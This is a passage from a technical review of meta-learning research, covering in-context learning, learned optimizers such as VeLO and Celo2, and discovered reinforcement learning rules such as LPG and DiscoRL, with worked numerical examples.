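In 2020 a similar ability appeared in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, not on a set of learning tasks. But if a prompt contained some examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, GPT-3 could often give the right answer to a new case without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

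GPT-2 had shown a weak ability to learn from its prompt, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test whether this ability would grow with size. On most tasks, larger models did gain more from examples in the prompt, but the results were uneven. Given examples, GPT-3 correctly removed random symbols inserted into a word 67% of the time, but it read a reversed word correctly only 0.4% of the time.

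Ordinary text helps explain where the ability came from. If a web page lists English words with their French translations, a network that picks up the pattern after a few lines will predict the next French word much better than one that doesn't. Picking up the pattern also helps with a table of football results or a program with an unusual naming style. Each document acts as a small task in which the earlier text supplies the examples and the later text is the test. Training averages the prediction error over a vast number of documents, so gradient descent favours weights that make good use of earlier text. Training on Hochreiter's changing functions favoured such weights for the same reason, though he and his colleagues had chosen the functions.

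Brown and colleagues compared their approach most closely to RL², with next-token training as the outer loop. GPT-3 is a Transformer and has no recurrent loop, but it can use the activations from every earlier position in its context. Meta-learning theory therefore describes GPT-3 fairly well, although the training procedure came from earlier language models.

It is less clear how much GPT-3 learns from a prompt and how much it recognises tasks it learned in training. Examples of translation in a prompt cannot teach a model French, but they can indicate that it should translate. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 probably learned artificial tasks, such as unscrambling words, from scratch, and that other tasks involved a mix of learning and recognition.

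*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) found evidence that a fixed network can become better at learning within a single context. GPT-3 performed several regression tasks in a row, each requiring it to predict one number from another. Its errors were lower on the last task than on the first, apparently because the earlier tasks had corrected its expectations about what such data look like.

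### Is it gradient descent?

Several researchers have proposed that Transformers learn from their context by running gradient descent internally. The case for this starts with some simple algebra. Suppose a linear model W starts at zero and has N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, gives:

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

The model's prediction for a new input x is then:

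Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

This is linear attention, with the example inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. For instance, if the example inputs 1 and 2 have the answers 2 and 4, and η is 0.4, gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for the input 3 is 6. Attention also gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, without calculating W.

This shows that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, but not that training leads it to do so. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues tested whether it does by training a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks. After a correction for scale, the trained weights nearly matched the ones they had derived by hand. The layer's predictions also agreed with those of gradient descent on data unlike the training data,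 where both got worse in the same way.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up learning. In another test, the inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens. The first layer learned to combine each input and its answer in one token, and the second carried out one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that they had tested small Transformers on simple problems, and that gradient descent might be only one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning.

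Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that GPT models learn from prompts by "implicit finetuning". They found that in-context learning and actual fine-tuning behaved similarly on real language tasks.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi disputed this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They pointed out that the regression experiments train a network directly to learn from examples and then test it on the same kind of task, whereas language models train on ordinary text. They also noted that the hand-derived weights are almost all zeros, unlike those of LLaMA-7B, a real language model. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a network could do the same calculation with few zeros if it represented its inputs in different coordinates.

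Shen and colleagues' strongest argument concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers can change with the order of the examples in its prompt. In-context learning therefore can't exactly match that form of gradient descent, though it could still match a version that processes examples one at a time, where order also matters. They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's predictions in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

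The theory is better established for small models trained on regression. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a result by Ahn and colleagues, who showed that the best such Transformer carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. Each additional attention layer can perform another step. These results do not necessarily apply to language models trained on ordinary text, and Shen and colleagues' experiments are a reason to doubt that they do.

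### What the network cannot change

In-context learning cannot change the weights that produce it, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a static form of metalearning. If training leaves a model with a poor way of using examples, the model can adapt somewhat within a context, as GPT-3 did over a series of regression tasks, but it starts the next context with the same flaw. Schmidhuber's self-referential networks of 1993 could in principle have altered their own learning procedure, because it was stored in weights that they could change.

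A large enough recurrent network could in principle store and run a new learning procedure in its activations, much as a computer runs new software on fixed circuits. None of these experiments shows a trained network doing this. Memory is one obstacle, because a recurrent network with 1,000 units has up to a million weights but only 1,000 activations in which to store what it learns. Schmidhuber gives this as one of his reasons for working on networks with fast-changing weights. Transformers have more room because they keep activations for every position in their context, but the length of that context is limited.

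Learning inside a fixed network is lost when the task or context ends. RL² clears its activations before each new task, and a language model starts every context with the same weights, whatever it learned in the previous one. Any lasting improvement has to be stored elsewhere. An agent's scaffold can save notes or successful examples to a file and add them to later prompts, which Ren and colleagues count as a form of self-improvement. The model must then learn from the notes again each time, using the same fixed procedure.

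## Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer changes a network's weights, as gradient descent does, whereas in-context learning leaves them fixed. The optimizer's update rule is learned through training instead of designed by a person. The same rule can train other networks, so what the outer loop has learned remains usable after a task ends.

Researchers usually compare learned optimizers with Adam, a hand-designed update rule from 2014. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by a step size, called the learning rate. A weight whose gradient is always 0.01 and one whose gradient is always 10 therefore move equally fast. A person still has to choose the learning rate, usually by trying several.

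### From synaptic rules to recurrent networks

*Learning a synaptic learning rule* (Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier, 1990) proposed writing the rule for changing a neural network's connections as a simple formula with adjustable parameters, and learning those parameters. Two later versions had 7 and 16 parameters and combined several biologically inspired signals, according to a brief description in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020).

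Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the formula with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Hochreiter and colleagues had used in 2001. Their inner loop is:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + f(gradient, state; φ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the network in training, f is the LSTM, the state is its memory of earlier steps, and φ stands for the LSTM's own weights. Ordinary gradient descent is the special case in which f just multiplies the gradient by a fixed negative number. The outer loop looks for the φ that minimises:

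L(φ) = average over tasks of [ℓ(θ(1)) + ℓ(θ(2)) + … + ℓ(θ(T))]

where ℓ is the loss on the task and T is the number of training steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues could have counted only the final loss, but adding up the losses along the way tells the outer loop something about every step. The same two loops later produced DiscoRL, an update rule for reinforcement learning.

A separate copy of the LSTM updates each weight of the network being trained. All the copies share the parameters φ, but each has its own state. The optimizer can therefore stay very small and still train a network of any size.

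In one test, the LSTM trained networks with 20 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. It reduced the loss faster than Adam and two other hand-designed rules, all with tuned learning rates. It also worked on networks with 40 hidden units or an extra layer, and on runs of 200 steps, although its meta-training used runs of only 100. But it failed when Andrychowicz and colleagues switched the function that each unit applies to its input from a sigmoid to a ReLU, a routine choice in network design.

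Research on learned optimizers descends directly from the theory. Andrychowicz and colleagues built on Hochreiter's experiments and described Schmidhuber's self-modifying networks as perhaps the most general approach, though very difficult to train. They gave up some of that generality by using an LSTM that could change another network's weights but not its own, which Adam adjusted in the outer loop.

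### Why meta-training is hard

Researchers call the outer loop meta-training. To evaluate a given φ, the outer loop must train a network with it, so one outer step can take as much computation as an ordinary training run. To improve φ by gradient descent, it must also compute how every step of that run depended on φ. This is called unrolling the run, and over many steps the resulting gradients can vanish or explode.

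A network with one weight shows the problem. Suppose the loss is w², w starts at 1, and φ is the step size α of ordinary gradient descent. Each step multiplies w by 1 − 2α. With α = 0.95, w shrinks in magnitude by 10% per step, and after 100 steps the loss is less than a billionth. With α = 1.05, w grows in magnitude by 10% per step, and the loss reaches about 190 million. The gradient of the final loss with respect to α is about 0.0000003 in the first case and 70 billion in the second, so no single outer step size suits both. In a real network, tiny changes to φ can also make training proceed quite differently, so the outer loss changes this sharply in many places.

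Cutting the run into short pieces, and computing gradients within each piece, limits the explosion. Andrychowicz and colleagues used pieces of 20 steps. However, this biases the outer loop towards rules that give quick results. Suppose a weight starts 10 away from its best value, and each step moves it by α times an estimate of the remaining distance, with a random error of standard deviation 1. These are the average squared distances that remain:

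| Step size α | After 5 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 0.05 |

An outer loop that measured results after only five steps would choose a step size of 0.5, although after 100 steps the average squared distance from the target is more than six times smaller with 0.1. With the larger step size, the optimizer gets near the target quickly but then keeps moving too far in response to the random errors.

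Choosing tasks for meta-training is also difficult. Researchers can collect images and text from the internet, but they have no comparable supply of training tasks, and large tasks take too much compute to repeat thousands of times. They therefore meta-train on small networks and hope that the learned rule also works on large ones.

### Evolution strategies and truncated runs

Evolution strategies estimate the outer gradient without differentiating through the run. In a common version, the outer loop adds a small random change ε to φ and trains a network, then subtracts the same ε and trains the network again from the same start on the same data. The estimate is:

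ε · (L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)) / 2σ²

where σ is the typical size of the changes. If φ were a single number, σ and ε were both 0.01, and the two losses were 2.3 and 2.1, the estimated slope would be 10, so the outer loop would lower φ. With many parameters, it averages the estimates from many random changes.

Evolution strategies need no record of the intermediate steps. They also average the outer loss over a small neighbourhood of φ, which smooths out the cliffs. However, the resulting gradient estimate is noisy and takes many training runs. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) combined evolution strategies with a second gradient estimate and kept adjusting the weight on each. The resulting optimizer trained small image classifiers faster than Adam in wall-clock time as well as in number of steps.

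Persistent evolution strategies, a later version, also work on short pieces of a run. The outer loop updates φ after each piece, perhaps every 50 steps, but lets the network continue training from where it was. It keeps a running total of all the random changes in that run and uses the total to estimate how φ affects each new loss. If a change helps at first but does harm later, the estimates include the later harm, which removes the bias from cutting runs short. A run of 2,000 steps allows 40 updates of φ instead of one, although each estimate is noisier.

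### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer that can train any network should be able to train another learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues tried this in 2020. They first meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, using Adam in the outer loop and roughly 5,000 CPU-years. On new tasks of the same kind, it did better on average than Adam with the best of 14 learning rates, but worse than a hand-designed optimizer with the best of 1,000 combinations of settings.

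They then put the finished optimizer in Adam's place:

1. A new learned optimizer starts with random weights.
2. It trains a batch of small networks, and evolution strategies estimate how its weights should change.
3. The finished optimizer turns that estimate into the actual change.
4. The process repeats for 10,000 outer steps.

The finished optimizer trained new optimizers about as fast as Adam did with a well-chosen learning rate. Matching Adam was notable because none of the 6,000 tasks resembled training an optimizer. Performance got worse beyond 10,000 steps, probably because the finished optimizer had only been trained on runs of up to that length. It also made no progress until Metz and colleagues limited the size of the gradients in the same way as they had for Adam.

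The first round produced no gain to compound, and even a real gain might not have compounded. Suppose a learned optimizer trains every kind of network, including other optimizers, with 20% less compute than Adam. Producing the next optimizer would then take 20% less compute, but if that optimizer were only as good as the first, it would also save 20% compared with Adam, not the 36% that compounding would give. For gains to compound, the saved compute has to go toward producing a better optimizer, for instance through longer meta-training, and the design must have room to improve. Metz and colleagues compared their experiment to a compiler that can compile its own source code, translating it into a form a machine can run. An improved compiler can make itself run faster by recompiling itself, but repeating the step changes nothing further.

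In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained learned optimizers without Adam. They started with ten randomly initialized optimizers and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, it then assigned a new trainer at random. The process ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 CPU cores.

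At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, with losses that grew out of control. After several days they matched a version of Adam that used one learning rate for all tasks. Their progress then sped up, and they finally outperformed a version of Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, though only on the tasks used for meta-training.

This is the clearest case so far of a changed system becoming better at making further changes, though the selection procedure, the tasks and the design of the optimizers stayed fixed. But the speed-up came as the optimizers went from useless to competent, when any working trainer would be a great improvement on a random one. Metz and colleagues did not show that progress kept accelerating after that, or that the final optimizers were better than ones Adam could have trained with the same computing power.

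### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained VeLO, the largest attempt at a general-purpose learned optimizer, with about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's specialised chip for machine learning). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at roughly ten times the computing used to train GPT-3.

In VeLO, an LSTM receives summary information about each block of weights, such as the average size of the gradients, along with the fraction of the training run completed. It generates the weights of a tiny network with four units per hidden layer, which computes the change to each individual weight. Meta-training used evolution strategies on complete runs and optimized only the final loss. VeLO learned to start with small steps, increase them quickly and shrink them towards the end, a schedule that people often program by hand.

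VeLO beat Adam, whose learning rate had been tuned, on all 83 test tasks, each small enough to finish within an hour on one chip. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half of them. A single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of another hand-designed optimizer on more than 85% of the tasks. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group.

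These results did not extend to conditions far from those in meta-training:

- **Model size:** VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers above roughly 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters it was unstable, and it did worse than a hand-designed optimizer that nobody had tuned.
- **Length of training:** VeLO became unreliable at around 200,000 steps. On one task that involved predicting properties of crystals, it was far ahead of the baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more gave worse results than shorter ones.
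- **Type of task:** In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested VeLO independently on the MLCommons tasks. VeLO did not reduce the training loss faster than its competitors and did not always find better solutions. It also needed tuning for each problem, although Metz and colleagues had presented it as needing none. The user must at least specify the planned number of training steps in advance, and VeLO performs badly if training continues beyond that. The strong results on the 83 small tasks may well be correct, but they are a poor predictor of VeLO's performance on larger ones.

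Metz and colleagues also used VeLO to train a new optimizer with the same design as VeLO, on a cluster of about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, then diverged after about 500 steps, even though VeLO's meta-training tasks had included training other learned optimizers. VeLO had more success training an optimizer with the simpler design from 2020, which kept improving over three days. By then the new optimizer matched Adam on more than half of the test tasks but had not overtaken it. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

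### Small tasks and large models

By 2026, meta-training took far less compute than before. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks in which a small network classifies images of 8 by 8 pixels. They made it work on much larger networks mainly by limiting what it learns. Celo2 computes the direction of each update, while a person sets the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam. It also rescales every update to a standard size, so unfamiliar gradients can't cause an enormous step.

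One test trained an ImageNet image classifier, a task about 30,000 times larger than those in meta-training, and ran 25 times longer than any meta-training run. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps and also beat tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the meta-training tasks, Celo2 stayed stable and again did better than both VeLO and AdamW.

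Part of this success comes from hand-designed components. Celo2 uses AdamW for some parameters, such as biases. For the rest, it uses a step from Muon, a 2024 optimizer. This step treats the update to a layer as a matrix and adjusts it to have roughly equal strength in every direction, which keeps a few directions from dominating.

Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million parameters. One variant of Celo2 differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing a learned update instead of a running average of gradients. Its final loss was 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. This gap could easily be due to chance, so in this test the learned update was about as good as the simple average it replaced. Standard Celo2 had a slightly higher loss of 3.3679.

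*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELO, a method for meta-training optimizers for long training runs. Other methods always restart networks from random weights, so the optimizer is trained far more on the beginning of a run than on the end. ELO saves a checkpoint from each run where the loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed, and starts many later runs from there. This alone made meta-training unstable, so ELO first trains the new optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually shifts its objective to reducing the loss.

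Huang and colleagues meta-trained their optimizers on the same kind of tiny image tasks, in less than seven hours on one GPU. When training an ImageNet classifier, a simple learned optimizer reached 75.2% accuracy with ELO, up from 32.1% without it. AdamW reached 74.0%, and their best optimizer, ELO-Celo2, reached 76.4%. On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, ELO-Celo2 also achieved a lower loss than Muon, the optimizer it had imitated, but Muon had the lowest loss on the model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest larger-scale meta-training as a remedy.

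### When meta-training pays for itself

Huang and colleagues write that hand-designed optimizers such as Adam and Muon still dominate in practice. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi language models, has published a version of Muon for large-scale training. Automated program search produced Lion, a short optimization formula that needs no neural network. Large developers disclose little about how they train their newest models, so some may use learned optimizers privately, but none is publicly known to rely on one for its main models.

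Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose meta-training costs M, an ordinary training run costs C, and the learned optimizer saves a share s of that cost. After N runs the total saving is N × s × C, so meta-training has paid for itself when:

N = M / (sC)

Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. If a run takes one TPU-hour and VeLO saves three-quarters of it, VeLO must replace about 3.9 million runs to save as much compute as its training used. Fewer runs are needed if VeLO also reduces tuning. For example, if one 15-minute VeLO run replaces 15 one-hour trials of Adam, it saves 14.75 hours per problem, and VeLO recovers its training compute after about 200,000 problems. For runs that take 1,000 TPU-months each, a 10% saving would recover it after 40 runs. But runs that large usually train models well above the size at which VeLO became unreliable.

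Celo2 makes M, the compute used for meta-training, very small. It took 4.5 GPU-hours, which a single run of 450 GPU-hours would recover if Celo2 saved just 1%. The obstacle is now s, the fraction of compute saved, which has to be measured against the best available alternative. If Muon reaches a lower loss with the same compute, s is negative and no number of runs will recover even a small M. Savings in steps can also be misleading. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo2's matrix calculations make each step take about 1.3 times as long as with Adam, so it must finish in about 23% fewer steps to match Adam's training time.

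Reliability matters too, especially for a developer planning one very expensive run. If a learned optimizer cuts the cost of each attempt by 5%, from C to 0.95C, but one attempt in 20 fails at the end and has to start again, the average cost of a completed run is 0.95C divided by 0.95, which is C, so the failures cancel the saving.

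## Machine-discovered reinforcement learning rules

An optimizer such as Adam or VeLO determines how to reduce a loss, but someone has to choose the loss first. In reinforcement learning, that choice is much of the difficulty. An image classifier is trained with the right answer for each image, but an agent that loses a game after 300 moves learns only that it lost. Its update rule must specify what the agent should predict and which targets its predictions and actions should move towards. Since 2020, researchers at DeepMind have trained networks to determine both the predictions and the targets.

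### Values and bootstrapping

Most hand-designed rules make the agent predict its return, which is its total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. A value function gives this prediction for each situation, or state. If the predictions are accurate, the agent can tell whether a move improved its prospects without waiting for the game to end.

Many rules learn values by bootstrapping, which means that they build the target for one prediction partly out of another:

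target for V(s) = r + γV(s′)

Here V(s) is the value of the current state, r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves a value all the way to its target. On the first walk only C's value changes, to 1. On the second walk B's value becomes 0.9, and on the third A's becomes 0.81. If the agent later steps from A into a dead end, its expected return drops to 0, and the rule can immediately make that step less likely.

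DQN, DeepMind's 2015 rule for playing Atari games, learns a value for each action from targets of this kind. Actor-critic rules such as A2C and PPO also learn the probability of taking each action, and raise it for actions that turn out better than predicted.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Earlier attempts to discover reinforcement learning rules supplied a conventional value function and learned only how to update the policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) left out the value function to test whether training would find a replacement.

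In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), each agent outputs its action probabilities and a list y of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. The update rule is an LSTM that reads 20 steps of the agent's experience backwards. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y before and after the step. It returns a number π̂ and a target list ŷ, and the agent's weights then move in this direction:

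π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α∇D(y, ŷ)

The first term raises the probability of the chosen action a if π̂ is positive and lowers it if π̂ is negative. The second term moves y towards ŷ. D measures the difference between them, and α sets the term's weight. The LSTM does not receive the agent's observations or its list of possible actions, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

Meta-training was unstable because y can help only once the rule has learned both to put something informative into it and to use it when calculating π̂. The outer loop ran 960 agents at once in 15 simple environments. Ten were small grid worlds with objects to collect, and the others were chains of states in which the first action determined a reward up to 50 steps later. After every five agent updates, the outer loop differentiated through them and adjusted the LSTM to increase the agents' reward.

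LPG beat A2C in most of these environments. A variant with a conventional value function did much worse than LPG, so learning what to predict was an important part of the gain. In the grid worlds, some entries of y were high near rewarding objects and spread to nearby squares, as values do. Given y, a small network could recover the true values almost as accurately as standard value learning. It could also recover values for lower discount factors, which a single conventional value does not contain. LPG had learned a substitute for a value function and a form of bootstrapping to maintain it.

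Oh and colleagues then used LPG to train agents on 57 Atari games, which are very different from the 15 toy environments. The agents exceeded human scores on 14 games, though A2C was better overall. Atari had some influence on the rule, because the researchers chose its best version and settings using results from two of the games. They also added a hand-designed correction that slightly improved the scores.

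### DiscoRL

Five of LPG's seven authors later worked on a much larger version, DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. Its update rule is again a neural network, called the meta-network. Discovery works as follows:

1. A large population of agents starts learning, each in its own environment.
2. The meta-network, which starts with random weights, reads a stretch of each agent's experience. It outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions.
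3. Each agent takes a gradient step that moves its outputs towards the targets.
4. After a number of these steps, the outer loop measures the agents' rewards and computes how they depended on the meta-network's weights. It averages the result over the population and adjusts the meta-network.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the meta-network sets a target of 70% for the first. One gradient step of size 1 moves the agent to about 60%. The outer gradient estimates whether a slightly higher target, say 71%, would have led to more reward after the update. If so, the outer loop changes the meta-network so that similar experience produces a higher target next time. Differentiating through whole agent updates takes a lot of memory. A technique from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) cuts that memory use by up to a factor of ten.

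The released rule, Disco103, has about 755,000 parameters. *disco-torch*, a community version of the code, documents its structure. For each state, agents output 600 numbers with no assigned meaning, plus another 600 for each action. One part of the meta-network processes stretches of experience backwards, like LPG's LSTM. A slower part keeps a memory over the agent's whole lifetime and uses it to adjust the first part. The rule can therefore behave differently early and late in training, even though its own weights are frozen.

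DiscoRL is less radical than LPG in that its agents also learn ordinary action values from hand-designed formulas, and the meta-network uses these values in its calculations. DiscoRL therefore only had to find something useful to add to value functions, rather than a substitute for them as LPG did.

The first discovery run used 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. According to a reader's summary, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), new agents trained with it averaged 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Disco57 beat every earlier hand-designed rule on the benchmark, including the one used by MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. Disco57 had an advantage because discovery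 had fitted it to these same games, although the agents started from scratch. Hand-designed rules have some of the same advantage, because researchers have refined them on Atari for years.

Results in unfamiliar environments are better evidence. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional first-person tasks. They then added both to the discovery set, bringing it to 103 environments, and discovered a stronger rule, Disco103. They also ran tests on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. The discovered rules beat the best existing methods on some of these benchmarks and were competitive on others. They also worked for agents with more parameters and more training data than those used in discovery, whereas VeLO broke down at larger scales.

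The discovered predictions contained information about large rewards arriving soon and about how random the agent's choices were about to become. An ordinary value function does not distinguish one large reward from many small ones, and it does not explicitly represent the agent's future behaviour. According to the reader's summary, the rule also bootstraps from these predictions, though nobody programmed it to.

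Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 cores, as Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN*. That is about 123,000 core-hours, 320 times as many as LPG took on an older chip. The rule's weights are public, so others can use it without repeating the search.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests Disco103 in a setting that its discovery did not cover, where agents learn together and each one's surroundings change as its partner learns. In a navigation task, training raised the team's score by 1.07 points. But when the trained agent played with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 points lower than before training, so the agent's own skill had not improved. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, by 0.09 points. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored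 18.5 with the partner it had trained with, but with unfamiliar partners it scored 3.0 and Disco103 scored 10.0.

### Random games instead of human ones

DiscoRL improved as its makers added more varied environments, but people had designed all 103 of them. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested whether random games could replace them. In each GREMLIN game, the state is a list of 32 numbers and the agent has four actions. A neural network with random weights computes the next state, and the episode ends after 128 steps. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the one chosen by a hidden random strategy, and the other half depends on a random scoring of the next state.

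Many such games could be trivial or impossible to learn, so Gaspard kept a game only if a version of DQN learned to beat simple behaviour, such as repeating a fixed sequence of actions. A single discovery run then used 16 of the first 48 games that passed, following DiscoRL's procedure with smaller agents. The run took 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps of experience, compared with about 34 billion steps for Disco57.

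Gaspard compared the finished rule with its untrained starting version on the 16 discovery games, four new random games and six human-designed ones. The finished rule did better on all 26, but DQN beat it on 25. On the new random games, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The human-designed games were harder for it, as these average scores show:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
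|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, a decade older than Disco103, also beat it on four of the six games. The agents in these tests were small, learned for only 4 million steps, and in the Atari games read the console's memory instead of the screen. Agents in DiscoRL's discovery process learned from images for 20 to 200 million steps. Disco103's advantage over hand-designed rules may therefore depend on conditions similar to those in which it was discovered.

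GREMLIN's improvement over its untrained version suggests that a rule can learn something general about learning without any human-made games. The method still depends on human design, since Gaspard chose the form of the games and the rewards, and a hand-designed learning rule screened the games. Whether the games pose the right learning problems probably matters most. Adding the delayed-reward chains to LPG's toy environments greatly improved its transfer to Atari. GREMLIN's games give informative rewards at every step, but in Acrobot an agent must build momentum over many steps before reaching the goal.

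There was only one discovery run, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result was luck. Gaspard trained several agents per game, and their scores varied widely. In Space Invaders, three scored above 270 while the other two scored 19 and 34. Those agents were all trained by the same rule, and another discovery run might produce a much better or worse rule. There was also no run of the same size on human-designed games, so the shortfall against Disco103 could come from the random games, from having about 150 times less experience than even Disco57, or from both.

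### Other ways to find a rule

Outer gradients are only one way to search for a learning rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared several ways in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), using LPG and other learned components of reinforcement learning as test cases. They trained neural networks to act as learning rules, trained second networks to imitate them, fitted short formulas to the networks' outputs, and had the language model o3-mini propose rules as code.

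The language model needed to test only tens of candidates, and people could read the rules it wrote. When it redesigned the part of PPO that limits how far each update changes the agent's behaviour, its versions stayed close to the original PPO and did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. When asked to write an optimizer with about 20 inputs, the model failed to use them, and a neural network did far better. Fitting formulas also failed with that many inputs. Copying a learned rule into another network of the same size sometimes improved its transfer to new tasks and required no new experience.

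Goldie and colleagues could not try the language model on LPG because it had no known algorithm of that form to start from. A neural network can start from random weights, which makes it better suited to finding unfamiliar rules, though the resulting rules are almost impossible to interpret. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, and today's language models are far stronger than o3-mini, so the ranking may not hold today. But *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's best rules recombined known mechanisms.

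### How close this comes to the theory

Only the search in DiscoRL is automated, although the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua described DiscoRL as a learning system that "does not require human intervention". People designed the environments, the rewards, the agents' networks, the meta-network's inputs and outputs, and the outer loop. The outer loop makes the changes indicated by its gradient estimates, which depend on those rewards.

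The search can also find only rules that fit its format. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) presented Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills lasting many steps and can choose one as if it were a single action. Wayfarer used conventional bootstrapped values and set a record on ten especially hard Atari games for agents that learn from a single stream of experience. DiscoRL could not have found this design, because its meta-network sets targets for an agent's existing outputs and cannot add new kinds of action.

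The LPG paper cites Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis and 1993 weight matrix as early work on learning to learn, but its design differs from both. LPG and DiscoRL keep the rule separate from the agent instead of storing both in the same weights, so one rule can train agents with different networks and actions. The drawback is that nothing an agent learns can change the rule after discovery ends.

The discovered rule does not improve the process that discovers rules either. LPG's outer loop used A2C, a hand-designed algorithm, and produced a rule that beat A2C in most of the training environments. Oh and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle replace A2C, which would include LPG, but nobody appears to have tried this. The matched comparison that Han and colleagues propose would run discovery once with A2C in the outer loop and once with the discovered rule, then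 test which of the two resulting rules trains agents better in unfamiliar games. Metz and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution, because when they used their learned optimizer to train new optimizers, it only matched Adam.

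## Automated search for architectures and algorithms

Update rules stored as networks, such as Disco103 and VeLO, are hard to interpret. Other researchers have searched for learning methods in readable form, as programs, formulas or network designs. Such a search generates designs, trains or runs them, scores the results, and builds new designs from the best ones. It does not have to differentiate through a training run, so it can change things that have no gradient, such as the number of layers in a network. But a score doesn't show how to improve a design, so these searches usually need many trials.

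### Neural architecture search

A neural network's architecture is its plan of layers and connections. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one network to design others. This network, a recurrent network called the controller, generated each design as a series of choices, such as the number and size of the filters in each layer. The system trained each new network to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, then rewarded the controller based on that network's accuracy on held-out photographs. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that earned higher rewards.

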